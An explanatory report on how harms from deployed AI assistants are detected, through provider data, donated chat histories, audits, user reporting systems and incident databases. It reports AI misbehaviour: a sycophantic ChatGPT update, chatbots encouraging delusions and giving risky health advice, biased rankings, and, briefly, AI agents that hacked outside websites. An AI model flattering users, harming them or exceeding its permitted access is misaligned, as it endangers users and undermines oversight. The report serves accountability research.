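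The wording of any duty would affect how hard providers look for danger. A company liable only for threats that its staff have seen can reduce its risk by employing fewer reviewers, while one liable for every threat in its data may report thousands of harmless users to protect itself. A duty to search with reasonable care and to refer cases above a published threshold would weaken both incentives, but a court could enforce it only if the company kept a record of the flags it dismissed.

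## What can providers not see, and who else can see it?

OpenAI had the messages that Adam Raine and the Tumbler Ridge attacker sent, so the disputes are about what it did with them. Many other harms never appear in a provider's data, or appear only in fragments too small for anyone to recognise.

### Conversations outside the provider's reach

Companies that pay for a model generally expect the provider not to read what they send. Anthropic left business customers out of its published Clio results. Some providers offer zero-retention terms, under which they keep no copy of a conversation once the model has answered. They may still be able to run classifiers on messages as they arrive, but they can't search past conversations for a problem nobody had thought of at the time. People mostly do hiring at work, so these limits probably hide more conversations about job applicants than about symptoms.

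Other companies build products on a provider's model. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning service that runs on GPT-4. Duolingo knows what the product is for and what its users do with it, while the company that hosts the model receives only the requests. A request to score a paragraph from 1 to 10 could come from a language school or a tool that ranks applicants.

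Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder still to monitor. A cloud company that hosts one can see how much its customers use it, but if a hospital runs one on its own computers, the developer sees nothing. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks and shares information about the use of open models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want incident reporting to cover every organisation in the supply chain. The hospital could hold both the model's answers and the patients' records, which is an advantage over OpenAI, which has no such records for most people who ask ChatGPT about their health.

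People also divide their questions among assistants. If a man asks for reassurance about his marriage 30 times a week, split evenly among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each provider sees only ten requests. In Allan Brooks's case, OpenAI had the weeks of delusional conversation, while Google had the exchange that helped him out of the delusion.

Even a provider with every conversation would miss most of what happened afterwards, especially to people who never used the model.

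### Three kinds of information

For the ten recruiters and their assistant, the table shows who holds each of the three kinds of evidence that Stein and colleagues distinguish.

| Kind of information | What it covers | Who usually has it | In the résumé example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | Which companies and industries use a model, and how much | The company that hosts the model | The employer's account and number of requests |
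| Application use | What people do with a product | The company that runs the product | The recruiters' requests and the assistant's answers |
| Impacts and incidents | Effects on people, harmful events and near misses | Employers, hospitals, public agencies and the people affected | Interview lists and applicants' ages |

If the recruiters use ChatGPT, OpenAI has the first two kinds, because it develops the model, hosts it and runs the product. If they use another company's recruiting product built on GPT, that company has the second kind, and its contract may stop OpenAI from examining it. The employer has the third kind in both cases.

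Privacy makes it hard to match the assistant's answers to interview decisions. The employer can't simply send its applicants' details to OpenAI, nor can OpenAI simply send back what individual recruiters typed. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because figures on which industries use a model could show competitors where to find customers, as Stein and colleagues point out. Pratt and Tanjaya add that companies may fear legal scrutiny if they disclose their products' effects. An employer that paid for the matching could end up giving rejected applicants the evidence to sue it.

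Stein and colleagues think governments are best placed to combine the information. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Office for National Statistics can legally require businesses to answer its surveys. Governments could use a similar power to measure how much each industry uses AI models, which would supply part of the missing exposure data. These figures would not link a model's answer to a particular applicant. An independent body would need access to both sets of records to do that.

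### What people's own ChatGPT histories reveal

Researchers can get conversations from users instead of providers, since ChatGPT lets people download their entire history. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Software on each participant's computer removed names and email addresses before anything was sent.

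The researchers identified 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated ChatGPT's replies from 1 (riskiest) to 7, based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

Between 21% and 26% of the health conversations in each country were high-risk. The share was 40% to 48% when people asked about managing a condition, but 8% to 12% when they wanted general health information. Some of the danger was to people other than the user, as when ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

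Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had Gemini re-rate 5,657 conversations after telling it what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk. For example, advice to fast may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer a month ago. The share rated high-risk rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%. Part of the increase may come from the instructions, because telling Gemini to consider a user's vulnerabilities gives it more reasons to rate a reply as risky. Re-rating the replies with a different user's history would show how large that effect is.

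Gemini flagged 128 conversations in a sample of 400 as high-risk. One researcher read those 128 and found a specific fault in every one. The most common faults were wrong or harmful advice (61 conversations) and failure to refer the user to a professional (56). This suggests that Gemini raised few false alarms, although the researcher knew which conversations it had flagged. The check doesn't measure how many risky replies Gemini missed.

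The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though this is based on fairly few conversations. The researchers mention longer conversations as one possible explanation for the rise. A longer conversation has more chances to include a bad reply, so the share can rise even if individual replies don't get worse. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of a low score, 11% of conversations with four replies would be high-risk, compared with 26% of those with ten.

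The donors were paid online workers who agreed to share years of private conversations. Those in India and Pakistan were disproportionately young and male. People with the most distressing histories may have refused, which would make the estimates too low. People who rely heavily on ChatGPT may have been more willing to take part and may have contributed more conversations. The figures therefore don't show how common risky advice is in any of the four countries. The researchers also had no medical records, so they don't know how many donors followed the advice or became ill.

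### Searching psychiatric records for chatbots

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his group searched the notes that staff had written about patients in one region's psychiatric services. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, there were more than ten million notes, covering nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The group searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings.

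Aarhus University's *New research* reports on 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is 0.07%, but this isn't a rate of harm, because the 54,000 include people who never used a chatbot and the search found only problems that reached the notes. For a case to be counted, the patient had to mention the chatbot, staff had to think it worth recording, and the note had to contain a search term. A note that mentioned only "Gemini" would not have matched. If 30% of affected patients mentioned their chatbot and staff recorded half of those mentions, the search would find 15% of cases, so 38 known patients would imply about 250 affected.

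Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks greater staff awareness explains part of the increase in such notes over time.

The selection can also exaggerate the harm. Everyone in the records was already receiving psychiatric care, so the results are weak evidence about other users. Someone who is becoming delusional may also turn to a chatbot because of the delusion. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that such reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. It adds that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they have discussed with it.

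The missing conversations are often still in the patient's account. Doctors could ask patients for permission to read these conversations, which would at least show whether the delusion came up before the chatbot encouraged it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's method of collecting ChatGPT histories would work for this, though a severely ill patient may be unable to give valid consent.

### How companion chatbots respond to distress

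In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined about 47,000 messages to and from three chatbots. Users of two of them, Replika and Character.AI, had donated 553 transcripts. The researchers kept 145 after excluding very short conversations and role-play unrelated to the user's real life. In a controlled study, 110 participants talked to the third chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, every week for four weeks.

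An AI model sorted the users' messages into five categories, such as requests for help and expressions of inner distress. It sorted the replies into seven, including practical advice, follow-up questions and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message, using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the preferences that would best explain a system's choices. Overall, counting the replies would have predicted new conversations about as well, but inverse reinforcement learning did better where examples were scarce.

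When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was about 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give practical advice, while Replika mostly asked questions. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask a follow-up question, by about 8 percentage points a week, and more likely to set limits on the conversation or refer the user to outside help. An auditor who tested it only in the first week would have missed these changes.

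It is less clear whether the change was harmful. Chu and colleagues see it as a gradual withdrawal from people who need someone to engage with them, whereas Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count a missing referral as one of ChatGPT's main failures. Both views are reasonable, because a person with chest pain needs a referral and a lonely person may mostly need a conversation. A provider therefore can't judge safety by counting referrals. Neither study followed users to find out which replies helped them.

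The people who donated Replika and Character.AI transcripts chose what to share, so they could leave out the conversations they found most embarrassing. A few very long transcripts supplied most of the Replika messages. Half of the Replika transcripts had 30 messages or fewer, but the average was 564. The GPT-4.1 participants used a chatbot set up for research with minimal instructions. Some of the differences between the three chatbots may therefore reflect who took part and how the researchers collected the data.

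### How an audit goes out of date

An outsider can also test a model without seeing anyone's conversations, for example by sending it résumés that differ only in their dates. But a provider can change a general model at any time. An audit of ChatGPT's honesty completed on 23 April 2025 would have been out of date two days later, when OpenAI released its sycophantic update.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated the same audit over 13 months. Models from five providers read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, while the founder's name and university varied. The audit consisted of 248,400 requests made in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

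A year after the first round, only one of the four models was still available through the type of access that Facchini used. Providers had retired two, and the hosting service had stopped offering that access for a third. The remaining model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a fixed date in its name. When Facchini sent it the same prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French names over White American ones had apparently disappeared.

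None of these individual changes is statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of names in the audit (36) and the number of effects tested. But the nine effects together changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), which is fairly good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, though not of exactly how. The 2025 responses also came without a record of which model produced them, so Facchini can't determine whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it ran it.

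Facchini calls the first possibility version drift. The provider keeps the same model but changes something around it, such as a safety filter or default setting. In product drift, the provider retires the model or puts another behind the same name. Google did this in October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, which a customer might never read.

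A new model can have the same bias in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor gave them about €9,000 more, which an auditor who checked only the amounts would have recorded as an improvement, but it funded them 33 points more often.

The general finding held up much better than the exact numbers. Every model favoured elite founders in all 16 runs of the main test. Facchini therefore suggests auditing a group of models, including successive versions, rather than just one. This would detect widely shared biases, such as the preference for younger candidates that Bone and colleagues found in most of their models, but not a fault that appears in only one release.

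Annual audits like those in New York City are too infrequent to keep up with model changes. None of the six companies whose policies Facchini examined promised a year's notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral normally promised six months' notice for their main models, but each gave only three months for its model in the study. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces a change.

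### What a version record would fix

Providers don't announce many of their model changes, so Facchini also wants every response to identify the model that produced it. Each response would include the model name the customer requested, the model actually used and a "fingerprint" of its configuration. An employer could then see when its model changed and which decisions an earlier audit covered.

Suppose the employer discovers its age gap in December and finds that the recruiters' assistant changed in June. If it had recorded which version produced each answer, it could compare older applicants' results before and after the change. It could also test the old version with altered dates, if that version was still running. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't guarantee an outside auditor can use them.

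A record that contains only the model's name would miss some changes. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although its reported version stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once, and so can't tell whether Anthropic changed something or the model's results normally vary that much. Providers would also need to record changes to filters and settings, and auditors would need to repeat the test several times to learn how much variation is normal. Employers would have to save recruiters' prompts, because a change in wording can alter the results even if the model stays the same.

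### Can researchers demand the data?

Most outside researchers depend on donated conversations, public products or a provider's goodwill. Anthropic, for example, could decline to repeat its pilot with outside researchers. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to certain data from very large online services.

The DSA now applies to ChatGPT, at least in part. On 31 August 2026, the EU classified it as a Very Large Online Search Engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT must meet the category's extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier.

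It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, which is a precedent for a narrower reading.

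The law lets independent researchers, including those at nonprofits, get data that is already public on a service's website or app. This data is useful for studying social media posts but probably less useful for studying ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. Researchers at recognised research institutions can also apply for non-public data if they meet further conditions, such as publishing their results free of charge.

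The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe how researchers apply for non-public data through a national regulator. The project must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, which can include discrimination or serious harm to mental health. The regulator in the country where the provider is established has 80 working days, or about four months, to send the provider a formal request or explain why it won't. It can extend that deadline. The provider can ask for changes, for example because the data doesn't exist, but it can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds. Researchers may have to analyse sensitive data in a secure system without taking a copy.

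The process has been slow so far. Researchers could apply for data access from 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly about social media, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

If regulators decide that the DSA covers ChatGPT's chat function, a researcher could ask OpenAI how often people in the EU use it to rank job applicants and whether the company has tested those rankings for age bias. The DSA's access rules don't apply to employers, so the researcher would still need at least one employer's cooperation to find out whether anyone had lost an interview.

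## Can reports from users reveal a harm nobody was looking for?

A provider's classifiers are built to detect harms that someone has defined, and outside auditors mostly test for biases they already suspect. Someone who has had a bad experience with an assistant may describe a problem that neither the provider nor the auditors had thought of. Users exposed OpenAI's sycophantic update within days, but that fault affected everyone at once and made for funny posts. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that many serious faults affect few people and would never go viral. They propose permanent systems for collecting and pooling people's reports.

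### From one complaint to a pattern

In aggregated individual reporting, people report specific experiences with one named system, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. Anyone the system affects could be allowed to report, including people who never used it. The table is based on four examples from the paper.

| System | Who reports | What a report contains | Finding that triggers action | Possible action |
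|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | People who received it | Vaccine, side effect, age and sex | A side effect is more frequent than expected | Further research, public warning |
| A bank's loan algorithm | Loan applicants | Demographic details, claim of discrimination | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Legal case |
| AI medical scribe | Healthcare workers | Comments, the AI's text and their edits | A recurring error matters clinically | Feedback to the vendor, guidance for staff |
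| ChatGPT | Users | Conversation and comments | Dangerous behaviour is widespread | Return to an earlier version |

The vaccine example comes from a working system, the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The scribe example comes from a study of real feedback, and the other two are hypothetical. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

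A provider that ran a reporting system could check reports against its own records and correct the model, but it could also keep embarrassing findings to itself. An outside body could publicise such findings, but would know little beyond what people chose to report. For example, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm.

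Unlike an ordinary complaints service, these systems analyse reports together. VAERS staff, for example, look for side effects that appear unusually often across all the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This may help the customer. Academics have also found worrying trends across the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analysing them together.

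### Comparing reports without an exposure figure

To turn reports into a rate of harm, an analyst needs to know how many people were exposed, and outsiders rarely have that figure. Drug regulators face a similar problem because they often don't know how many people have taken a medicine. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, doesn't require that number because it compares the share of a medicine's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for other medicines.

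Suppose a provider receives 1,000 reports about a new version of its assistant, and 30 of them mention that it encouraged someone to stop taking medication. Of 9,000 reports about other versions, 60 mention the same problem. The ratio is

(30 / 1,000) / (60 / 9,000) = 3% / 0.67% = 4.5.

The problem's share of reports is 4.5 times as large for the new version. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the harm is 4.5 times as common, because the ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If the new version had an unpopular layout that prompted another 2,000 complaints, the 30 reports of dangerous advice would make up only 1% of the 3,000 total. The ratio would fall to 1.5, even though the number of reports of dangerous advice hadn't changed. Conversely, a version with few ordinary faults could have a high ratio because its users had little else to report.

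### When to sound the alarm

Reports keep arriving, so analysts have to check them repeatedly, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tested each week's reports with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 41%. A sequential test avoids this by comparing a running score with a threshold that accounts for repeated checks.

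Suppose 1% of reports normally mention the medication problem, and the provider wants to know if the share has risen to 2%. After each report, the analyst adds the logarithm of how much more likely that report would be if the share were 2%:

- A report that mentions the problem adds ln(0.02 / 0.01), or 0.693.
- Any other report adds ln(0.98 / 0.99), which is negative and so subtracts about 0.010.

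The threshold depends on the error rates the provider will accept. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, it is ln(0.90 / 0.01), or 4.5. If the score falls to about −2.3 before reaching 4.5, the analyst concludes that the share is still 1%. The analyst can then start again from zero, though each new run adds another small chance of a false alarm.

If the true share is 2%, the score rises by an average of 0.0039 per report, so it takes roughly 1,150 reports to reach 4.5. About 23 of them will mention the problem. A provider that receives 1,000 reports a day would get the alarm in just over a day, while a hospital that receives ten a day would wait nearly four months. If the share jumped to 5%, it would take only about 180 reports to trigger the alarm.

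The provider could run 200 of these tests at once and divide the 1% false-alarm rate among them, so it doesn't have to guess which kind of complaint will become important. The threshold would rise to 9.8, and detecting an increase from 1% to 2% would take about 2,500 reports, a little over twice as many as before.

### Tests on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, used sequential tests to find groups that a system harms more than others. They compared each group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. The comparison depends on two things:

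share of reports / share of people exposed = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group makes per case of harm, divided by the average number. If a group makes up 12% of the people exposed and files 21% of the reports, the ratio of its share of reports to its share of people is 1.75. An analyst who is confident that the group's relative reporting is at most 1.25 can conclude that its rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 / 1.25).

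The researchers first ran their tests on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The first alarm came after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how large a disparity it required, and in every case it correctly identified men aged 18 to 29. It would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021, before studies identified young men as the worst-affected group.

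This result is impressive, but the researchers selected the myocarditis reports because they already knew of the harm. They suggest that an administrator at the time could have learned of it from doctors' published cases. The tests did find a group that nobody had singled out in advance. Young men also get myocarditis more often than most people for other reasons, so an alarm alone couldn't show that the vaccine was the cause.

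The mortgage test used real decisions but simulated reports. The data covered about 183,000 rejected applications to three large US lenders in 2019, and a rejection counted as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. There were 115 groups, defined by age, sex and race. In the most favourable simulation, 90% of the rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position. In the least favourable, these figures were reversed.

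The researchers' preferred version of the test looked for groups whose share of the reports was at least 1.2 times their share of applicants. It first flagged a group after an average of 638 reports in the favourable simulation and 403 in the unfavourable one. In both cases, the flagged group had a rate of harm about 1.7 times the average. When the researchers raised the threshold to 1.8, the test needed about 16,400 and 4,600 reports, respectively.

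Alarms came sooner when the wrong people complained, so fast results warrant caution. In the unfavourable simulation, one quicker but less rigorous version, set to a ratio of 1.6, needed only 271 reports to raise an alarm, but the groups it flagged suffered the harm just 5% more often than average.

### Finding a problem before anyone has named it

Both experiments started with a known type of harm. To discover a new one, someone has to read what people wrote or sort it with software. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, using doctors' comments on an AI scribe, a product that drafts medical notes from conversations with patients. Doctors in a large US hospital system could comment on each note inside the app. The researchers grouped the comments by topic, removed those unrelated to safety and grouped the remaining 390 again.

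The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as wrong doses and misspelled drug names. The next largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine. This group seemed to reflect one sleep specialist who commented very often, so the scribe was not necessarily worse at sleep medicine. Doctors had commented on fewer than 1% of 50,123 appointments. Of the 470 doctors, 415 wrote no comments, and one wrote 151 of the original 467.

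The comments are good evidence that the errors occurred, but they are a poor guide to how common the errors were, because a doctor who notices a wrong dose may just correct it without leaving a comment.

Sometimes a single comment is enough to reveal a harm. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a similar product whose developers linked each comment to a record of their investigation. They received only about 107 comments in three months, but one issue involved one patient's data contaminating another's, a problem hospitals would investigate without waiting for a statistical test.

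*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a search for unknown harms in a general assistant. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's usage data, so they analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used software to identify recurring topics from the posts, and sequential tests to check whether particular topics were becoming more common. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The tests would have triggered an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update made such use a public concern.

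That date is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the therapy topic by hand, when they already knew it would matter. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have thought to monitor them. The first set of topics, learned in March 2023, never produced an alert about therapy because it described the later posts too poorly.

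An increase in posts about therapy also doesn't mean that harm has increased. A fifth of the posts that were about therapy but not companionship described how ChatGPT had helped. The alert would still have been valuable, because OpenAI would have learned from it that a sensitive use was growing and deserved study.

People post about what they find worth mentioning. Posts about programming declined over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT to write code had become ordinary. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment, although such use made up only about 2% of messages in an earlier OpenAI study. Complaints can therefore show how much something matters to people even when it makes up little of their use.

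### Why most people never report

To report a harm, a person has to recognise it, know that an AI was involved and know where to complain. Even people who recognise a harm often don't report it. Older Americans reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans Over 60* (Novak, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects the reports, estimates that the true figure was between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion. By that estimate, the reports covered between 2.5% and 22% of the losses, even though fraud victims can see that their money has gone.

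Complaints about AI are far fewer. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported in 2025 that an FTC database used by law enforcement contained about 200 complaints about major AI companies, when ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users. Some had little to do with safety, such as one in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) that accused OpenAI of keeping data it claimed to have deleted.

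At least seven people told the FTC that ChatGPT had caused delusions, paranoia or emotional crises, according to *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm*. Several of them went to the FTC because they couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI. Seven complaints can't show how common such crises are, but they could have prompted someone to investigate. The public learned about the complaints because journalists requested the records.

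It is unclear whether the FTC has acted on any of these complaints. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, but declined to comment further. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the agency's later demands for information to safety incidents. The companies had recently disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked outside websites, so those disclosures may have prompted the investigation more than consumers' complaints did.

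### Publicity and organised campaigns

Reports can change even when the system hasn't. If a news story about an assistant's medication advice raised the share of reports mentioning that advice from 1% to 2%, the sequential test would flag the increase just as it would if worse advice had caused it.

The test is also easy to manipulate. Each matching report adds 0.693 to the score, so seven in a row would take it from zero past the threshold of 4.5. One angry user could send seven in an afternoon, and an organised group could send thousands, using a chatbot to vary the wording. A sincere person can have much the same effect by accident, as the case of the sleep specialist shows.

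An administrator can reduce these problems by counting each person once per problem and by checking a random sample of reports against the original conversations, which is easier for a provider than for an outsider. Neither measure corrects for publicity that prompts many people to report real problems they would otherwise have ignored. The resulting alarm would point to a real harm, but one that existed before the reports increased.

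### Which harms would appear in the reports?

User reports are best at revealing harms caused by discrete events. For example, someone who becomes ill after following a chatbot's advice has a reason to complain and can identify the date and the conversation. Even a rare fault can stand out if several people describe it in similar terms.

A statistical disparity is much harder to find. The employer with 2,000 applicants interviews 10% of the 500 older applicants and 20% of the 1,500 younger ones, which leaves 450 older and 1,200 younger people without an interview. Suppose one in ten of them complains, which is a high estimate because they don't know an assistant was involved. The employer then receives 165 complaints, 45 from older applicants. Older people are a quarter of all applicants, so with equal treatment we would expect about 41 of the 165 complaints to come from them.

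Nobody would notice four extra complaints. Older applicants fail to get an interview 90% of the time, but so do most applicants of any age, so the older group's rate is only 1.09 times the average. By comparison, the groups flagged in the mortgage experiment were harmed at about 1.7 times the average rate.

Gradual changes are also difficult to detect, because users may not notice them. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may describe it as the best listener they have ever had. The Reddit study suggests that such posts can still be useful if an analyst looks for changes in how people use a product instead of waiting for complaints. Relatives may also notice what the user does not. One of the FTC complaints in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* was about the complainant's son. A feedback button inside ChatGPT would be little use to a parent who can't access the conversation,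 so a reporting system needs a form anyone can fill in.

The same form would help other people outside the conversation, but only if they knew about the assistant. A patient whose daughter had asked ChatGPT about his tablets could report bad advice once she told him where it came from, but the rejected applicants have nobody to tell them that an assistant was involved.

### Reporting a flaw instead of an injury

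Some faults don't need many reports, because one person can demonstrate them. In computer security, researchers routinely tell software companies about weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues trace the American system for coordinating this work to the Morris worm of 1988, which disrupted military and university computers. In response, the US government helped Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to study software bugs and work with businesses on them.

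Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI in 2025, with a standard worksheet for reporting flaws. Dai, Raji and colleagues consider such disclosure a useful start but note that it usually handles reports one at a time. Finding faults that become apparent only across many people would still require pooling reports.

Flaw disclosure is more likely than complaints to catch the age gap. Suppose one of the ten recruiters thinks a ranking looks odd, changes the dates on a résumé and finds that the same applicant moves from twelfth place to third. She could repeat the test several times to rule out chance, then send the prompts and answers to the provider. The provider could run the same comparison on thousands of résumés without knowing who got an interview.

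A recruiter might prefer not to report a problem, because the report would reveal that she had pasted applicants' résumés into an assistant, perhaps against her employer's rules. Aviation has a partial solution. Gailmard and colleagues describe a voluntary reporting system, run by NASA with the US aviation regulator, that protects people who report safety problems from penalties such as suspension of their flying certificates. An employer could promise its recruiters similar protection. But Gailmard and colleagues warn that voluntary systems can miss many events even with such protections.

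They also recommend that a new reporting system start with a narrow list of serious events, since a broad one can overwhelm the people who read the reports. This makes sense for compulsory reports, but a list can include only harms that someone has already thought of. A form for voluntary reports could ask a few fixed questions about the product, the date and the person affected, so that cases can be counted, and leave space for people to describe a problem that isn't on the list.

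## Do rising incident counts mean that AI is doing more harm?

Some of the harms that people report reach journalists, courts or the police, and from there public databases of AI incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new entries in the AI Incident Database for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The count rose by almost 50% in nine months, but AI did not necessarily become that much more harmful, because the count would also rise if more people used AI or if volunteers found more old news stories.

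### How three databases collect their cases

A nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors group the reports on each event under one numbered entry. An event qualifies if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in a harm or near miss. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. A few busy volunteers can therefore change the count noticeably.

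The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates the same job. Its monitor uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model discards irrelevant events, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event receives the most common label.

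MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity, and adds no cases of its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, such as financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels of severity. In a pilot check of ten incidents, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that two human experts agreed only weakly about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but such weak agreement is an easy standard to meet.

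The totals below come from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

| Database | Source of cases | Who classifies them | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers' submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | Numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Language models | About 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026 |
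| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Language models | 1,600 incidents |

### What one entry can stand for

The OECD's total is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's, partly because it includes hazards, which made up 37% of its entries in mid-2026. Hazards from early December include an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. Two entries concern the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

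The OECD's software also gathers articles about an event for only four days. If a lawsuit puts the event back in the news six months later, the monitor will probably count it as a new event. The labels can be wrong too. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but the monitor labeled a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident even though bank staff and police stopped it before the 81-year-old man lost any money.

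Incident totals also count each entry once, however many people it affects. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a Florida couple whom scammers targeted with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. Another covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, and a third covers a romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has tried to separate out incidents that harmed or endangered more than 1,000 or more than a million people, which helps when the news reports give a number.

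Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many. If the same model marked down older applicants at a hundred companies, an editor could reasonably record one incident, a hundred, or one for every lost interview.

### Which harms get into the news

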